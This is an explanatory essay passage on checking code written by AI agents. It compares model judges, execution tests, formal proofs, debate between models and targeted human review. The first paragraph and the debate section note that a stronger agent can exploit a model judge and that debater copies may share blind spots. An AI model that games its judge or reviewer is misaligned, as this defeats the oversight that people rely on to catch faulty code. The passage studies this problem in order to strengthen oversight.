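People who reject the argument usually propose another way to check code. *The Verification Horizon* explains why each method has drawbacks. Tests are easy to run and fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges are also easy to run and can assess more of it, but a stronger agent can exploit them. Expert review covers the most and is hard to game, but there aren't enough experts.

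People who would **rely on execution** reject the third premise, that a judge's opinion is accurate enough. The result of running a program doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. For example, a crash on the year 476 shows that a date function doesn't handle that year, even if the code could mislead a careful reader. OpenAI's reviewer improved when it could run code, so even supporters of model judges accept much of this argument. A team with trusted tests should run them before asking a model for its opinion. Without trusted tests, the expected outputs may also come from a model, so execution reduces what the judge has to get right but doesn't replace the judge.

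People who want agents to prove their code correct reject the fourth premise, because they don't expect any model judge's errors to stay bounded under training. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, however many attempts an agent makes and however long it has trained, and no model judge offers a guarantee close to this. The remaining weakness is the specification, so proofs help much less with something like a settings page, where most of the work is deciding what the page should do.

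**Models can debate before a judge.** One model defends the code, another attacks it, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. This approach is based on the view that the second premise is false for a judge working alone. The judge may be unable to check the code but able to check the one point on which the debaters disagree. If the attacker claims that a median function fails on [1, 2, 3, 4], the judge only has to check that list. Debaters could also narrow a dispute about 4,000 lines of code to a single function call, whose behaviour a person can look up.

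McAleese and colleagues suggest that a single critique may be much weaker than this kind of debate. The early results they cite are encouraging, since judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But those experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions with known answers about short stories the judge hadn't read, and debaters could quote the text.

Code is harder in one respect, because the defender can't point to a single fact that shows a program has no faults. The defender can only answer each attack, so a win is weak evidence that the code is correct unless the attacker is good at finding faults. If both debaters are copies of the model that wrote the code, they may both miss that the code mishandles lists of even length, and then the judge will never hear about it. Debate could make better use of what the models know, but it still depends on the fourth premise.

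Some people would **keep human review for high-stakes changes**. They accept that people can't read everything, but they reject the first premise for these changes. They also reject the fifth, because they don't trust people to stay alert once a model has told them that a change is safe. If a team could just manage to review all its code in 2024 and now produces 45 times as much, it can still read about 2% of it closely. That may be enough to cover the code that handles logins, payments and the monitoring of the agents. Reviewers could read those changes before seeing any model's verdict, so that a favorable one couldn't influence them.

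The difficulty is choosing the 2%. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a production service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly. Its automated reviewer flagged the change as critical because it would have broken the service's authentication, and the engineer fixed it before the merge. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it on their own. A rule that sent large changes to people would have missed it, and a rule based on which files a change touches works only if someone knows in advance which files can break authentication. A team that lets a model decide which changes people read has to trust the model's judgment about every change it doesn't pass on.
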